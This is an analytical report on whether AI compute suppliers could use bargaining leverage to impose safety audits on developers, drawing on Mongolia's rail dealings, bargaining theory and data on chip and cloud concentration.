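The largest new project was a 176-kilometre paved road between Choir and Sainshand, in the same corridor as the railway. MCC found that it cut the journey from Ulaanbaatar to Sainshand from 30.9 hours to 9.5, and that average daily traffic rose from 128 vehicles in 2009 to 1,544 in 2019. The paved highway to the Chinese border now competes with the railway for food and consumer goods. But close to 70 per cent of the vehicles on the new section in 2019 were cars, SUVs or vans, and the road cannot replace the railway for hauling coal and ore.

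Russia's half-share gave it a veto, which it used to block an outside inspection. But the grant belonged to Mongolia, not to the joint company, so Russia could not stop Mongolia from spending the money elsewhere. There is no evidence that Russia received anything in exchange for its refusal. It also lost out, because the railway it half owned went without up to $188 million of improvements.

MCC's position resembles that of a compute supplier asking for a safety term. It offered the rail money on condition that outsiders could audit the recipient. When the audit did not happen, MCC carried out its threat to withhold the money, but it still did not get the audit. According to Ochirkhuu, Mongolia's government, which stood to lose the most, already supported the audit. The people who could refuse it represented Russia, which valued the money less or disliked the audit more than Mongolia did.

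A compute supplier could run into the same problem. Threatening a developer's data centres puts pressure on the developer as a whole, but a safety audit may need the consent of a particular shareholder or business partner who would lose little if the threat were carried out. The supplier would have to know who could refuse consent and what they would lose by refusing.

MCC also made the audit easier to refuse by letting Mongolia spend the money on projects that did not need the railway's consent. This was sensible for an agency that wanted to reduce poverty, and the grant paid for a road and thousands of land titles. But it meant that refusing the audit put only the rail project at risk. A cloud supplier would weaken its safety term in the same way if it were willing to rent the developer similar capacity under a contract without that term.

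### Railways outside the joint company

Mongolia had started to work around the joint company before the audit failed. Its government once hoped the Ulaanbaatar Railway would lead the expansion of the network, but that would have required large commitments from both owners. In 2008 it founded a second company, Mongolian Railway, and kept all the shares. That company now operates more than 650 kilometres of freight lines, according to the *Summary of Investment Information* (2026) from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector lender. Russia owns no shares in it, so it has no shareholder's veto over what the company builds.

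Yet when Mongolia was free to choose, it first chose the Russian gauge. Parliament's 2010 railway policy called for more than 5,600 kilometres of new track, generally in that gauge, and gave priority to a long line running east from the southern coalfields. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank had recommended a direct line from the coalfields to the border with China, their main customer, only about 80 kilometres away. Mongolian Mining Journal attributes the decision to geopolitics, public opinion and the hope of developing domestic industry. Campi argues that building only southward lines would prolong Mongolia's dependence on China. On this view, the Russian gauge was useful to Mongolia because it kept Russia, as well as China, carrying its exports.

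Parliament relaxed the policy in October 2014. For the first time, it allowed some lines to the border to use the Chinese gauge, including one from the Tavan Tolgoi coalfield to the crossing at Gashuun Sukhait. It kept the Russian gauge for most of the others. The Tavan Tolgoi project then ran out of money, and builders stopped the earthworks in 2015. Mongolia had spent about $200 million on it by the time it was cancelled in 2016, according to News.MN's *USD 200 million wasted on Mongolian rail project?* (2018). Russia's veto had nothing to do with this failure. A line built outside the joint company avoids the veto but still needs funding.

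The clearest success so far is a bypass around Ulaanbaatar. It had been proposed for years as an improvement to the joint company's line, but nobody had secured the money. In 2025 the government gave the project to Mongolian Railway instead. The 127-kilometre line opened on 11 October 2026, according to *Багахангай–Хөшигийн хөндий–Эмээлт чиглэлийн 127.1 км төмөр замыг нээлээ* (2026), a report by Mongolia's public broadcaster, МҮОНРТ. Mongolian companies built it in about a year and a half. In June, IFC's proposed financing for part of the route was still on hold.

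A 17-kilometre extension followed in November and brought the total cost to $555 million, Interfax reports. The extension will carry more than five million tonnes of coal a year to the capital's power stations without sending it through the city centre.

Even with the bypass, Mongolia still depends on the joint company. The bypass uses the Russian gauge and branches off the Ulaanbaatar Railway at Bagakhangai station, and coal from the Baganuur mine must travel over the joint company's track to get there. A 2007 Mongolian law requires track owners to let other operators use their track, which makes it harder for the joint company to refuse. Mongolia needs Russian consent less than before because it can build a new line alone, but it still needs that consent to rebuild the old one.

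### A second rail crossing into China

Mongolia is also about to get its second railway into China, 70 years after the first. Workers finished laying track between Gashuun Sukhait and the Chinese port of Ganqmod on 8 December 2026, and trains should start running in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Track laying completed on 2nd China-Mongolia cross-border railway* (2026). The link is less than ten kilometres long, but its planned capacity is 30 million tonnes a year, compared with the total of about 35 million tonnes that the Ulaanbaatar Railway expects to carry in 2026.

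The builders laid track for both gauges, so Mongolian trains will be able to run through to the Chinese side and Chinese trains to the Mongolian side without either country having to convert its network. Cargo going farther will probably still have to change wagons at one end of the link or the other, because the networks beyond it still use different gauges. But the two railways can now choose at which end to do this.

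The crossing also moves some of Mongolia's dependence from Russia to China. Coal that leaves through Gashuun Sukhait can avoid the line that Russia half owns, but exporters need China to keep the border open and continue buying coal. Mongolia's government expects the project to lead to rail links at three other border points (Government of Mongolia, *Mongolia Moves to Ratify Agreement for Gashuunsukhait-Gantsmod Rail Project, Boosting Coal Exports*, 2025). These would partly protect exporters from congestion or an accident at one crossing, but China could still close them all.

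Russia's public response has been mild. In September 2025 its transport minister, Andrey Nikitin, said Russia was ready to discuss Mongolia's new connections to China but would have to consider the economics, according to TASS's *Russia ready to discuss construction of new railways with Mongolia* (2025). Russia also has influence over Mongolian railways beyond its shares. In 2019, for example, Russian Railways and the joint company agreed to give technical advice on one of the new state lines.

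### The joint company in 2026

Russia and Mongolia still own equal shares of the Ulaanbaatar Railway and are still discussing how to pay for its modernisation. According to News.MN, soon after Mongolia gave up the American rail money, its ambassador in Moscow urged the head of Russian Railways to modernise the line and asked about increasing the company's capital. The head of Russian Railways agreed that the line needed modernising.

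Sergei Pavlov, a deputy head of Russian Railways, said in September 2026 that Russia, Mongolia and China had all agreed to the current target of 50 million tonnes a year by the end of 2030. He added that the joint company's board had approved a list of priority works in outline but had not yet adopted it, according to ПРАЙМ's *В РЖД назвали цель Улан-Баторской железной дороги* (2026). On the same day Mongolia's transport minister, B. Delgersaikhan, called investment the most important question. The three countries were discussing whether to borrow from international banks and how the railway would repay the loans, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия, Монголия и Китай ищут инвестиции для Улан-Баторской железной дороги* (2026). Neither official proposed changing the equal shares.

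The disagreement over money has slowed the railway's renewal but has not stopped its growth. It carried 25.8 million tonnes in 2018, which CAREC considered close to its maximum, and is expected to carry 35 million in 2026, over a third more. The owners can evidently agree on smaller investments, such as the locomotive depot the company opened at Zamiin-Uud this year. Large ones still need money from both owners or from a lender, and a lender may well ask to see the accounts, as MCC did.

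## How dependence becomes bargaining power

Nepal bought nearly all its fuel from India in 2015, yet more than four months of shortages did not make its government redraw Nepal's provincial boundaries. A country or company can depend heavily on another and still refuse its demands. How much the dependent side concedes depends on what each side would have left if they stopped dealing with each other, and on what else they could trade to settle the dispute.

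### Power as the other side's dependence

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade gives one country power over another. Any government can stop trading with another country, and the threat to do so is stronger the more that country gains from the trade and the longer it would need to find other partners. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so ending the trade would have hurt both countries but Bulgaria far more.

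A country or company can gain this kind of power by offering unusually good terms. Germany paid its Balkan partners more than the world price for their crops, so they had more to lose if the trade stopped. A cloud supplier gains influence over a developer in the same way by renting it unusually cheap capacity. Hirschman also described how a country can defend itself by using trade to build up stocks and by shifting its purchases towards reliable partners. He called this the supply effect. In a column on interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen sees this defence today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make more of their own semiconductors.

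The sociologist Richard Emerson stated the idea more generally in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person or group simply "powerful", because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows the more B wants something A controls, and shrinks the more easily and cheaply B could get it elsewhere. A cloud supplier may therefore have great power over a start-up and almost none over Google, which has its own data centres.

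On this definition, A's power over B becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. India's quiet border with Bhutan is therefore not evidence that India lacked power over Bhutan.

Emerson thought unequal relationships tend to change, and listed four ways they can become more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one controls, or find another source. It can also make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join forces with others in its position. For an AI developer, this could mean training smaller models, building its own data centres, giving shares to its supplier, or forming a buying group with other developers. Nepal's transit agreement with China was an attempt to find another source.

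Emerson's theory came out of research on small groups, and its main illustration is children choosing playmates, so applying it to cloud contracts is an analogy. He identified one factor that raises dependence and one that lowers it, but left the exact relationship to be measured. A supplier therefore cannot use his equations to work out what price it could charge or what conditions it could add.

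### Splitting the gain from a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) had already proposed a way to calculate the terms when two people could both gain from a deal but had to agree on which one to make. He assumed that both were rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knew exactly what the other wanted.

The calculation starts from each party's disagreement payoff, which Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines as what it receives without an agreement. Nash set out conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other deal should make both parties better off. Two parties in identical positions should do equally well. Removing deals the parties had passed over should not change which deal they choose. Nash proved that the only settlement meeting these conditions is the one with the largest product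 of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

The answer is simpler if the parties can pay each other. They choose the deal that creates the largest total gain, then use a payment to divide that gain equally. The economist Rasmusen's intuition for the equal split is that whoever has the bigger share would lose more if talks broke down, and so has less reason to be tough.

Suppose a block of capacity is worth 100 to a developer, and the supplier could rent it to someone else for 40. If the developer has no alternative, a deal creates a gain of 60, of which each side takes 30, so the price is 70. Suppose instead that another supplier's capacity would leave the developer 30 better off after paying for it. The gain from dealing with the first supplier falls to 30, each side takes 15, and the price is 55. If *d* is the developer's disagreement payoff, the price is (100 + 40 − *d*)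 / 2.

| Developer's disagreement payoff | Total gain from a deal | Price | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The developer buys the same capacity from the same supplier in every row. It never uses its alternative, but the price falls by half a unit for each extra unit the alternative is worth. The amount the supplier's other customers would pay has an equally large effect. If a shortage raised that amount from 40 to 48, the price in every row would rise by 4.

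### Adding a safety term

Suppose the supplier now proposes a safety term, perhaps an outside audit before each release, that would leave the developer 8 worse off through expense and delay. Whether they agree to it depends on how much the supplier values the term.

If the term is worth only 2 to the supplier, it reduces the gain the two sides can share by 6. The supplier could still insist on it, but would have to lower the price to keep the split equal. With a developer that has no alternative, the price would fall from 70 to 65. The supplier would then have 65 in money and a term worth 2, or 67 in total, compared with 70 without the term. It does better to drop the term, and the same is true in the other two rows.

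If the term is worth 10 to the supplier, it adds 2 to the total gain, and the supplier and developer agree to it in all three cases. The price falls by 9 each time, to 61, 46 or 36. The term costs the developer 8, but the developer saves 9 on the price. The supplier gives up 9 for something worth 10, so each ends up 1 better off.

Leverage therefore determines how much the developer pays for its compute, but has no effect on whether it accepts the safety term. A supplier makes the same choice about the audit, and offers the same discount for it, whether the developer is desperate or well placed. This weakens the argument under test, which was supposed to rely mainly on leverage (premises 1 to 3). When the price can move freely, premise 4 requires the supplier to value the term more than it costs the developer, so a mild preference for safety is not enough.

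Suppliers can also obtain safety terms without leverage. Emerson observed that a weaker party often finds ways to make a demand less painful, and gave the example of factories that become more efficient under pressure to cut costs. If better testing tools reduced the developer's cost of an audit from 8 to 1, even a supplier that valued the audit at 2 would get it.

### When the price cannot move

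All this changes when the parties cannot pay each other in money. Nash illustrated the difference with two men, Bill and Jack, who swap belongings. Without money, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 from the swap and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over is an inefficient way for Bill to give Jack a little more. With money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack cash instead, and each would gain 9.

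Suppose a safety term would cost the developer 8 and is worth 2 to the supplier. The developer has a reason to accept the term only if it cannot offer money instead, because both sides would prefer a payment between 2 and 8.

Suppose the price is stuck at 55 and the supplier makes a final offer: accept the audit or find capacity elsewhere. If the developer accepts, it keeps 100 − 55 − 8 = 37. It will therefore accept if its alternative is worth 30, even though the supplier barely cares about the audit, and refuse if its alternative is worth 40. With the price fixed, leverage decides whether the term goes into the contract and limits how demanding it can be. A developer whose alternative is worth 30 would accept a term costing it up to 15, while one whose alternative is worth 40 would accept no more than 5.

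The final offer matters as much as the fixed price. At a price of 55, a developer with an alternative worth 30 and its supplier already gain 15 each. Adding the audit would cut the product of their gains from 225 to 119, so Nash's equally skilled bargainers would leave it out. They would include it only if the fixed price were well below what the supplier could otherwise get. At a price of 45, with a developer that has no alternative, the audit raises the product from 275 to 329. The supplier cannot use its leverage to get more money, so it gets the audit instead.

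A contract that a large developer negotiates with a cloud supplier resembles the version with a flexible price, because the two sides can trade a discount for a condition. Small customers who sign standard terms at a list price are closer to the fixed version. Two other cases can also resemble the fixed version: a long contract that settles the price for years but lets the supplier revise its rules of use, and a shortage in which the supplier keeps its list price and chooses among customers on other grounds. Frontier developers buy enough compute to negotiate, so the flexible version is the better starting assumption for them.

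The comparison with landlocked states could mislead here. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits charges on transit traffic to payment for specific services, so a transit state cannot openly charge whatever its neighbour would pay for passage. It therefore has more reason to use its leverage on other matters, as India did over tariffs, work permits and anti-aircraft guns. A compute supplier can raise its price instead, so transit disputes make non-monetary demands look like a more natural use of leverage than they are.

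### What the parties don't know

Nash assumed that each side knew the other's preferences. A real supplier has to guess what a developer could get elsewhere, and it can lose the customer if it guesses wrong.

Suppose the price is again fixed at 55, and the supplier does not know whether the developer's alternative is worth 30 or 40. If the supplier demands the audit and the developer accepts, the supplier gains 2. If the developer refuses and leaves, the supplier rents out the capacity for 40 instead of 55 and loses 15. The demand is therefore worth making only if the chance of a refusal is below 2 in 17, or about 12 per cent. If the audit were worth 10 to the supplier, the limit would be 40 per cent. The less a supplier values safety, the more confident it must be that the developer will accept before it demands an audit.

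Developers have a reason to exaggerate how good their alternatives are and how much the term would cost them. If the price is negotiable, a developer that claims an audit costing 8 would cost 9 might get a larger discount. But if it claims 12, the supplier may conclude that the audit isn't worth buying, and they both lose a term that would have benefited them.

Secrecy can also delay agreement. Chang, an economist at City University of Hong Kong, studied a seller who knows neither how much a buyer values a good nor what the buyer could get elsewhere. Even under the arrangement that is best for the seller, the two sometimes reach agreement late. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, showed that a seller who can break off talks and sell on the open market may end up worse off because of that option, since buyers who would pay little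 can no longer prove it by holding out. These results are about price, but a supplier trying to learn how much an audit would cost a developer faces the same difficulty.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The people a safety term protects usually have no part in the negotiation. Suppose the audit costs the developer 8, is worth 2 to the supplier, and would spare outsiders harm worth 20. Society would gain 14, but the two companies would still leave the audit out even if the price were flexible, because neither receives the 20.

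A government subsidy or legal liability could change the result by changing the supplier's motive, without changing its leverage. A subsidy of a little more than 6 would make the audit worthwhile for the two companies together. If a court could make the supplier pay for half of the harm, the audit would be worth 12 to the supplier, 4 more than it costs the developer.

The fixed-price version can produce the socially better outcome by accident. A supplier that cannot raise its price may impose the audit to gain 2 for itself, and outsiders gain 20. But the same supplier could use its leverage to impose a condition that does not improve safety.

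Flexible bargaining has a similar weakness when the supplier also trains models. SpaceX, for instance, rents capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. A supplier in that position might value a three-month delay to the developer's next release at 10, because it would sell more of its own model in the meantime. If the developer would lose 8 from the delay, the two will agree to it and split the gain, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Users who wanted a choice of models are worse off.

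### Hold-up

The developer's alternatives can also get worse after it signs. Hold-up means reopening the terms of a deal after the other party has made investments that it cannot move elsewhere. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher agrees to rent a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $1,500 a day to run and would earn only $1,000 a day above that elsewhere. Once the press is in place, the publisher could cut the payment to just over $2,500 a day and the owner would still do better to leave it there. If a second publisher nearby were willing to pay $3,500, the owner would have $2,000 a day at risk instead of $3,000.

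In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson called the change from many possible partners to one a "fundamental transformation". A buyer may choose among several competing suppliers at first, then find it expensive to leave once it has built its operations around one of them. Similarly, every new kilometre of Russian-gauge track made it more expensive for Mongolia to switch to the Chinese gauge.

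In the running example, a developer whose alternative is worth 50 signs at a price of 45. It then adapts its software to the supplier's chips, so moving would now cost it 20 and its alternative is worth only 30. If the supplier can reopen the price, an equal split of the gains raises it to 55. Chamath Palihapitiya predicted this kind of hold-up when he suggested that SpaceX could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and offer the capacity again at a multiple of the price, although his suggestion relied on a general shortage as well as on the cost of moving.

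Suppliers can also depend on developers. A supplier might build a data centre to one developer's design, in a place where other customers would pay only 10 for it instead of 40. If the developer's alternative is worth 30, renegotiating would lower the price from 55 to 40. A developer that is its supplier's only large customer may have more leverage than the supplier.

Both sides therefore have reason to fix the price in a long contract, which could let the supplier add safety terms later. Suppose the price is fixed at 45, but the supplier has kept the right to change its conditions of use. Once the developer's alternative has fallen to 30, it would accept the audit, because it would still keep 47, more than the 30 it could get elsewhere. A developer that expected this would ask for a lower price at the start or a clause ruling out new conditions. This approach is therefore most likely to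 succeed with a customer that didn't read the contract carefully, and it would probably work only once.

Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Klein and his co-authors' best-known case was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. They argued that GM bought the whole company in 1926 to escape hold-up. Ronald Coase reexamined the records and argued in 2000 that no hold-up had taken place. Even if Coase is right, companies may write long-term contracts or buy their suppliers because they fear hold-up.

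A supplier may also be able to do more harm than refusing a new deal would, for example by cutting off capacity in the middle of a training run. Nash excluded such cases in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. A threat changes the disagreement payoffs, and it helps the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Suppose a sudden cut-off would reduce the developer's payoff from 30 to 0 and the supplier's from 40 to 30, because the supplier would need time to find another customer. If the developer believes that the supplier would accept its own loss of 10, the price rises from 55 to 65.

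### A rival account of alternatives

Many economists think it is a mistake to assume, as the running example does, that a developer gets a better price whenever its alternative improves, even if it would never use that alternative. A developer that expects to keep 50 from a deal cannot credibly threaten to leave for an alternative worth 30, so the supplier has no reason to lower its price. According to the outside option principle, a party's alternative affects the deal only if it is better than what the party would otherwise get.

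The principle starts from what each side has while the talks continue. If the capacity stands idle and the developer has no other compute during the talks, neither side receives anything until they agree, so they split the full 100 equally and the price is 50. The supplier stays because its other customer would pay only 40. The developer also stays, because it keeps 50 and an alternative worth 0, 30 or 50 is no better. The price is therefore 50 in all three cases, whereas splitting the surplus equally gave 70, 55 and 45. If the developer's alternative were worth 55, the supplier would have to lower its price to 45 to keep the developer.

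Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the two approaches against each other in a laboratory. They criticised economists for "naively" treating outside options as disagreement payoffs, and found that the outside option principle predicted their subjects' bargains better. This is good evidence against using the simple formula everywhere, but the subjects faced no risk that a rival customer would take the goods while they negotiated.

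How much a party's alternatives count in bargaining can depend on whether it fears that talks will break down. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed talks in which the parties take turns making offers and settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. In both cases the result comes close to Nash's solution, given the right disagreement payoff. That payoff is what each party has during the delay if they are impatient, and what each would have after a breakdown if they fear one, so in the second case their alternatives count in full.

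During a shortage, another customer may take the capacity at any moment, and the original formula fits reasonably well. The outside option principle is more suitable when a supplier and a developer are renewing a contract and nobody else is waiting. The outcome then depends on who loses more from delay. Suppose the developer can keep working on old machines that are worth 30 to it while the new capacity stands idle. Splitting the remaining 70 would give a price of 35, which is less than the 40 the supplier could get elsewhere, so the price is 40. The developer gains from having machines it can use during the talks, but would have gained nothing from a mediocre offer by another supplier.

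The same disagreement applies to how much Nepal gained from its transit agreement with China. If alternatives count in full, even a very long route helps Nepal a little in its dealings with India. Under the outside option principle, the route doesn't help until India's terms become so bad that Nepal would send its cargo through China instead. It might still limit how much India could demand.

The earlier result about safety terms holds under both approaches. If the price is 50, a term that costs the developer 8 and is worth 10 to the supplier goes into the contract, and the price falls to 41. A term with the same cost that is worth only 2 to the supplier stays out. The fixed-price result also holds, because a developer facing a final offer must accept it or leave, so its alternative matters.

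### When governments control the chokepoint

In the examples so far, the party with leverage has made the deal itself. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) study how governments use companies and organisations that others depend on, in networks where most traffic passes through a few hubs. They distinguish this from one country's dependence on another for a particular good, which is closer to Nepal's position.

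Businesses usually build these hubs to save money, not to coerce anyone. SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between financial institutions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made the system more useful to the others and gave them another reason to stay. A government with authority over such a hub can cut off its adversaries, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

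Compute fits this description only in part. Farrell and Newman set aside commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Advanced chip packaging, most of which is done by one firm, is a much better candidate for a chokepoint than cloud services, where customers can choose among several large companies. A cloud supplier might still give a government something like the panopticon effect, because it can see how much compute each customer uses.

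A government could also obtain safety terms that no single supplier could. At a fixed price of 55, accepting the audit would have left the developer with 37, so it refused and could go to a supplier that did not require one, an alternative worth 40. If a government made every supplier require the audit, the audit would cost the developer 8 there too, and the alternative would be worth only 32. The developer would then stay and accept the audit. A flexible price would not let the companies avoid the audit either, because they could no longer agree to leave it out. The United States already uses its authority over chip companies in a comparable way when it requires export licences.

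Being a hub can also limit a company's own freedom. SWIFT once refused to admit the French postal service, La Poste, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT held a monopolistic position, and SWIFT had to open its network. A compute supplier that became impossible to avoid might no longer be able to choose its customers or set its own conditions.

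Not every government with a hub on its territory has the means to use it. Farrell and Newman argue that a state also needs suitable laws and institutions. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could gather information and cut others off, provided they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it lacked the institutions to demand that other countries be cut off from the network. Farrell and Newman present these two histories as a test of whether their theory is plausible. The histories do not establish how often such pressure changes its targets' behavior.

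## How far AI developers can choose among compute suppliers

Four industries supply compute to developers: one makes the machines that print chips, one manufactures the chips, one designs them, and one installs them in data centres. Premise 1 (few suppliers control compute) and Premise 2 (developers cannot readily replace a supplier) are most accurate for the companies that developers rarely deal with. The replacement times below are rough estimates.

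| Layer | Main companies | Concentration | Time to replace one | Contracts with developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML | one maker of the most advanced machines | probably a decade or more | none |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, Intel | TSMC has 75% of the foundry market | several years | rare |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia is the largest seller | months to years, depending on software | some |
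| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave | five companies own 71% of AI compute | months to a year and a half | yes |

### From chipmaking machines to data centres

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Development of the machines began in the 1990s, and chipmakers did not use them for large-scale production until about 2019. A rival starting today would at least know that the method works.

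Companies such as Nvidia design chips but own no factories, so they pay foundries to make them. Taiwan's TSMC had 75 per cent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent. The market scores about 5,700 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which makes it more concentrated than a market split equally between two firms. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

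Intel and Samsung can also make very advanced chips. Both had products from their newest, 2-nanometre processes on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were the companies' own laptop and phone processors, so they don't show that either could take over Nvidia's orders. A designer that changes foundry must also redo much of its chip's physical layout. New factories take years to start production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

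Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, and by most estimates its chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. AMD sells a competing product. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei makes Ascend chips, but Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks computing power, found no evidence that it sells many outside China.

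These competing designs often come from the same factories. Lapedus names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among TSMC's customers in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, so a developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with TPUs still depends on TSMC.

Data centres have more owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Not all of it is for rent, since Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps part of its fleet for its own models. In the wider cloud market, which includes ordinary storage and web hosting, Amazon had 28 per cent, Microsoft 21 and Google 14 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Their combined share was 67 per cent in the second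 quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

New cloud suppliers can still grow quickly. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI, went from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in about two years. SpaceX signed its first capacity agreement with Anthropic in May 2026, and Anthropic expected to have all the capacity from that series of deals by December. SpaceX could offer this timeline because it already had data centres. Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

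### No contract at the narrowest points

ASML sells to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which sell to chip designers such as Nvidia. To obtain a safety term from Anthropic, ASML would have to make TSMC demand it from Nvidia, Nvidia demand it from a cloud supplier, and the cloud supplier demand it from Anthropic. Any company along the way could refuse. Djibouti would have a similar problem if it wanted a concession from South Sudan, because South Sudan's trade reaches Djibouti through Ethiopia.

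A threat from so far up the supply chain would also affect companies it wasn't aimed at. TSMC could slow its deliveries to Nvidia, but that would hurt every developer that uses Nvidia's chips, including those that already test their models carefully. Even Nvidia may not know who will use a particular chip because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, its direct customer can be a company that assembles servers.

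Cloud suppliers know their customers and could add safety terms to their contracts, but they have more competitors than chip suppliers do. The argument this report tests holds only if one company both controls a chokepoint and has a contract with the developer, and most suppliers have only one of these.

### Which developers can choose

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, measured in thousands of Nvidia H100 chips. The ranges are wide because most developers don't publish their capacity.

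| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta's own fleet, with some rented |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | SpaceX's own fleet |

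Google has the most freedom. It held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own chips, according to Epoch AI. It could easily refuse a safety term from a cloud supplier, even though it now rents some capacity from SpaceX, but it would find it harder to refuse one from TSMC.

Meta owns large data centres and rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. It makes far fewer chips of its own than Google or Amazon and has to buy most of the chips it uses. Nvidia would therefore have more leverage over Meta than any cloud supplier.

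OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so premise 1 fits them best. Both spread their work over several suppliers, which weakens premise 2. But each supplier is hard to replace because the two developers need so much compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and few companies could provide even a fifth of that compute at short notice.

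Smaller developers can change supplier more easily than Anthropic can, because many clouds can supply a few hundred chips. But they have little bargaining power and usually have to accept standard terms from any supplier, and they may not be able to afford to rewrite their software for another kind of chip. There is little hard evidence about this group. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in May 2026 and said that their developers' hardware choices varied widely and that the developers disclosed little about them.

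Chinese developers have fewer options. They can use Huawei's chips, Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with US export controls, and cloud capacity abroad. American suppliers have less leverage over them than over American developers, because a company cannot threaten to withhold chips that its government already forbids it to sell.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

The best public evidence on a developer's supply contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. It dates from 26 October, and Anthropic amended it on 2 and 10 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

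The amounts below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the amount for SpaceX comes from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Owed regardless of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | yes |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | yes |
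| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | yes, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | only until either side ends the deal early |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. If Anthropic moved its work from Google to Amazon because it disliked a condition Google proposed, it would pay Amazon for the extra capacity and still owe Google the rest of the $121.3 billion.

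The same contracts give Anthropic some protection. It can end them if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Withholding capacity to impose a condition that was not in the contract might well be a serious breach, and the supplier could lose the minimum payments.

A supplier would take less risk by asking for safety terms when the contract is due to change anyway, and Anthropic's contracts change often. Anthropic signed its agreement with Google in March 2026, and the two companies were still amending it in October. The minimum rose from about $114.5 billion in the first prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amended one a week later. A developer that keeps buying more compute has to keep negotiating, even when its existing contracts run for ten years.

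The commitments also differ in how quickly the money is due. The three cloud minimums total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. SpaceX's capacity would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once fully delivered. Anthropic may spend more than the minimums, but these figures suggest that in 2027 it could depend more on SpaceX than on any of the three clouds.

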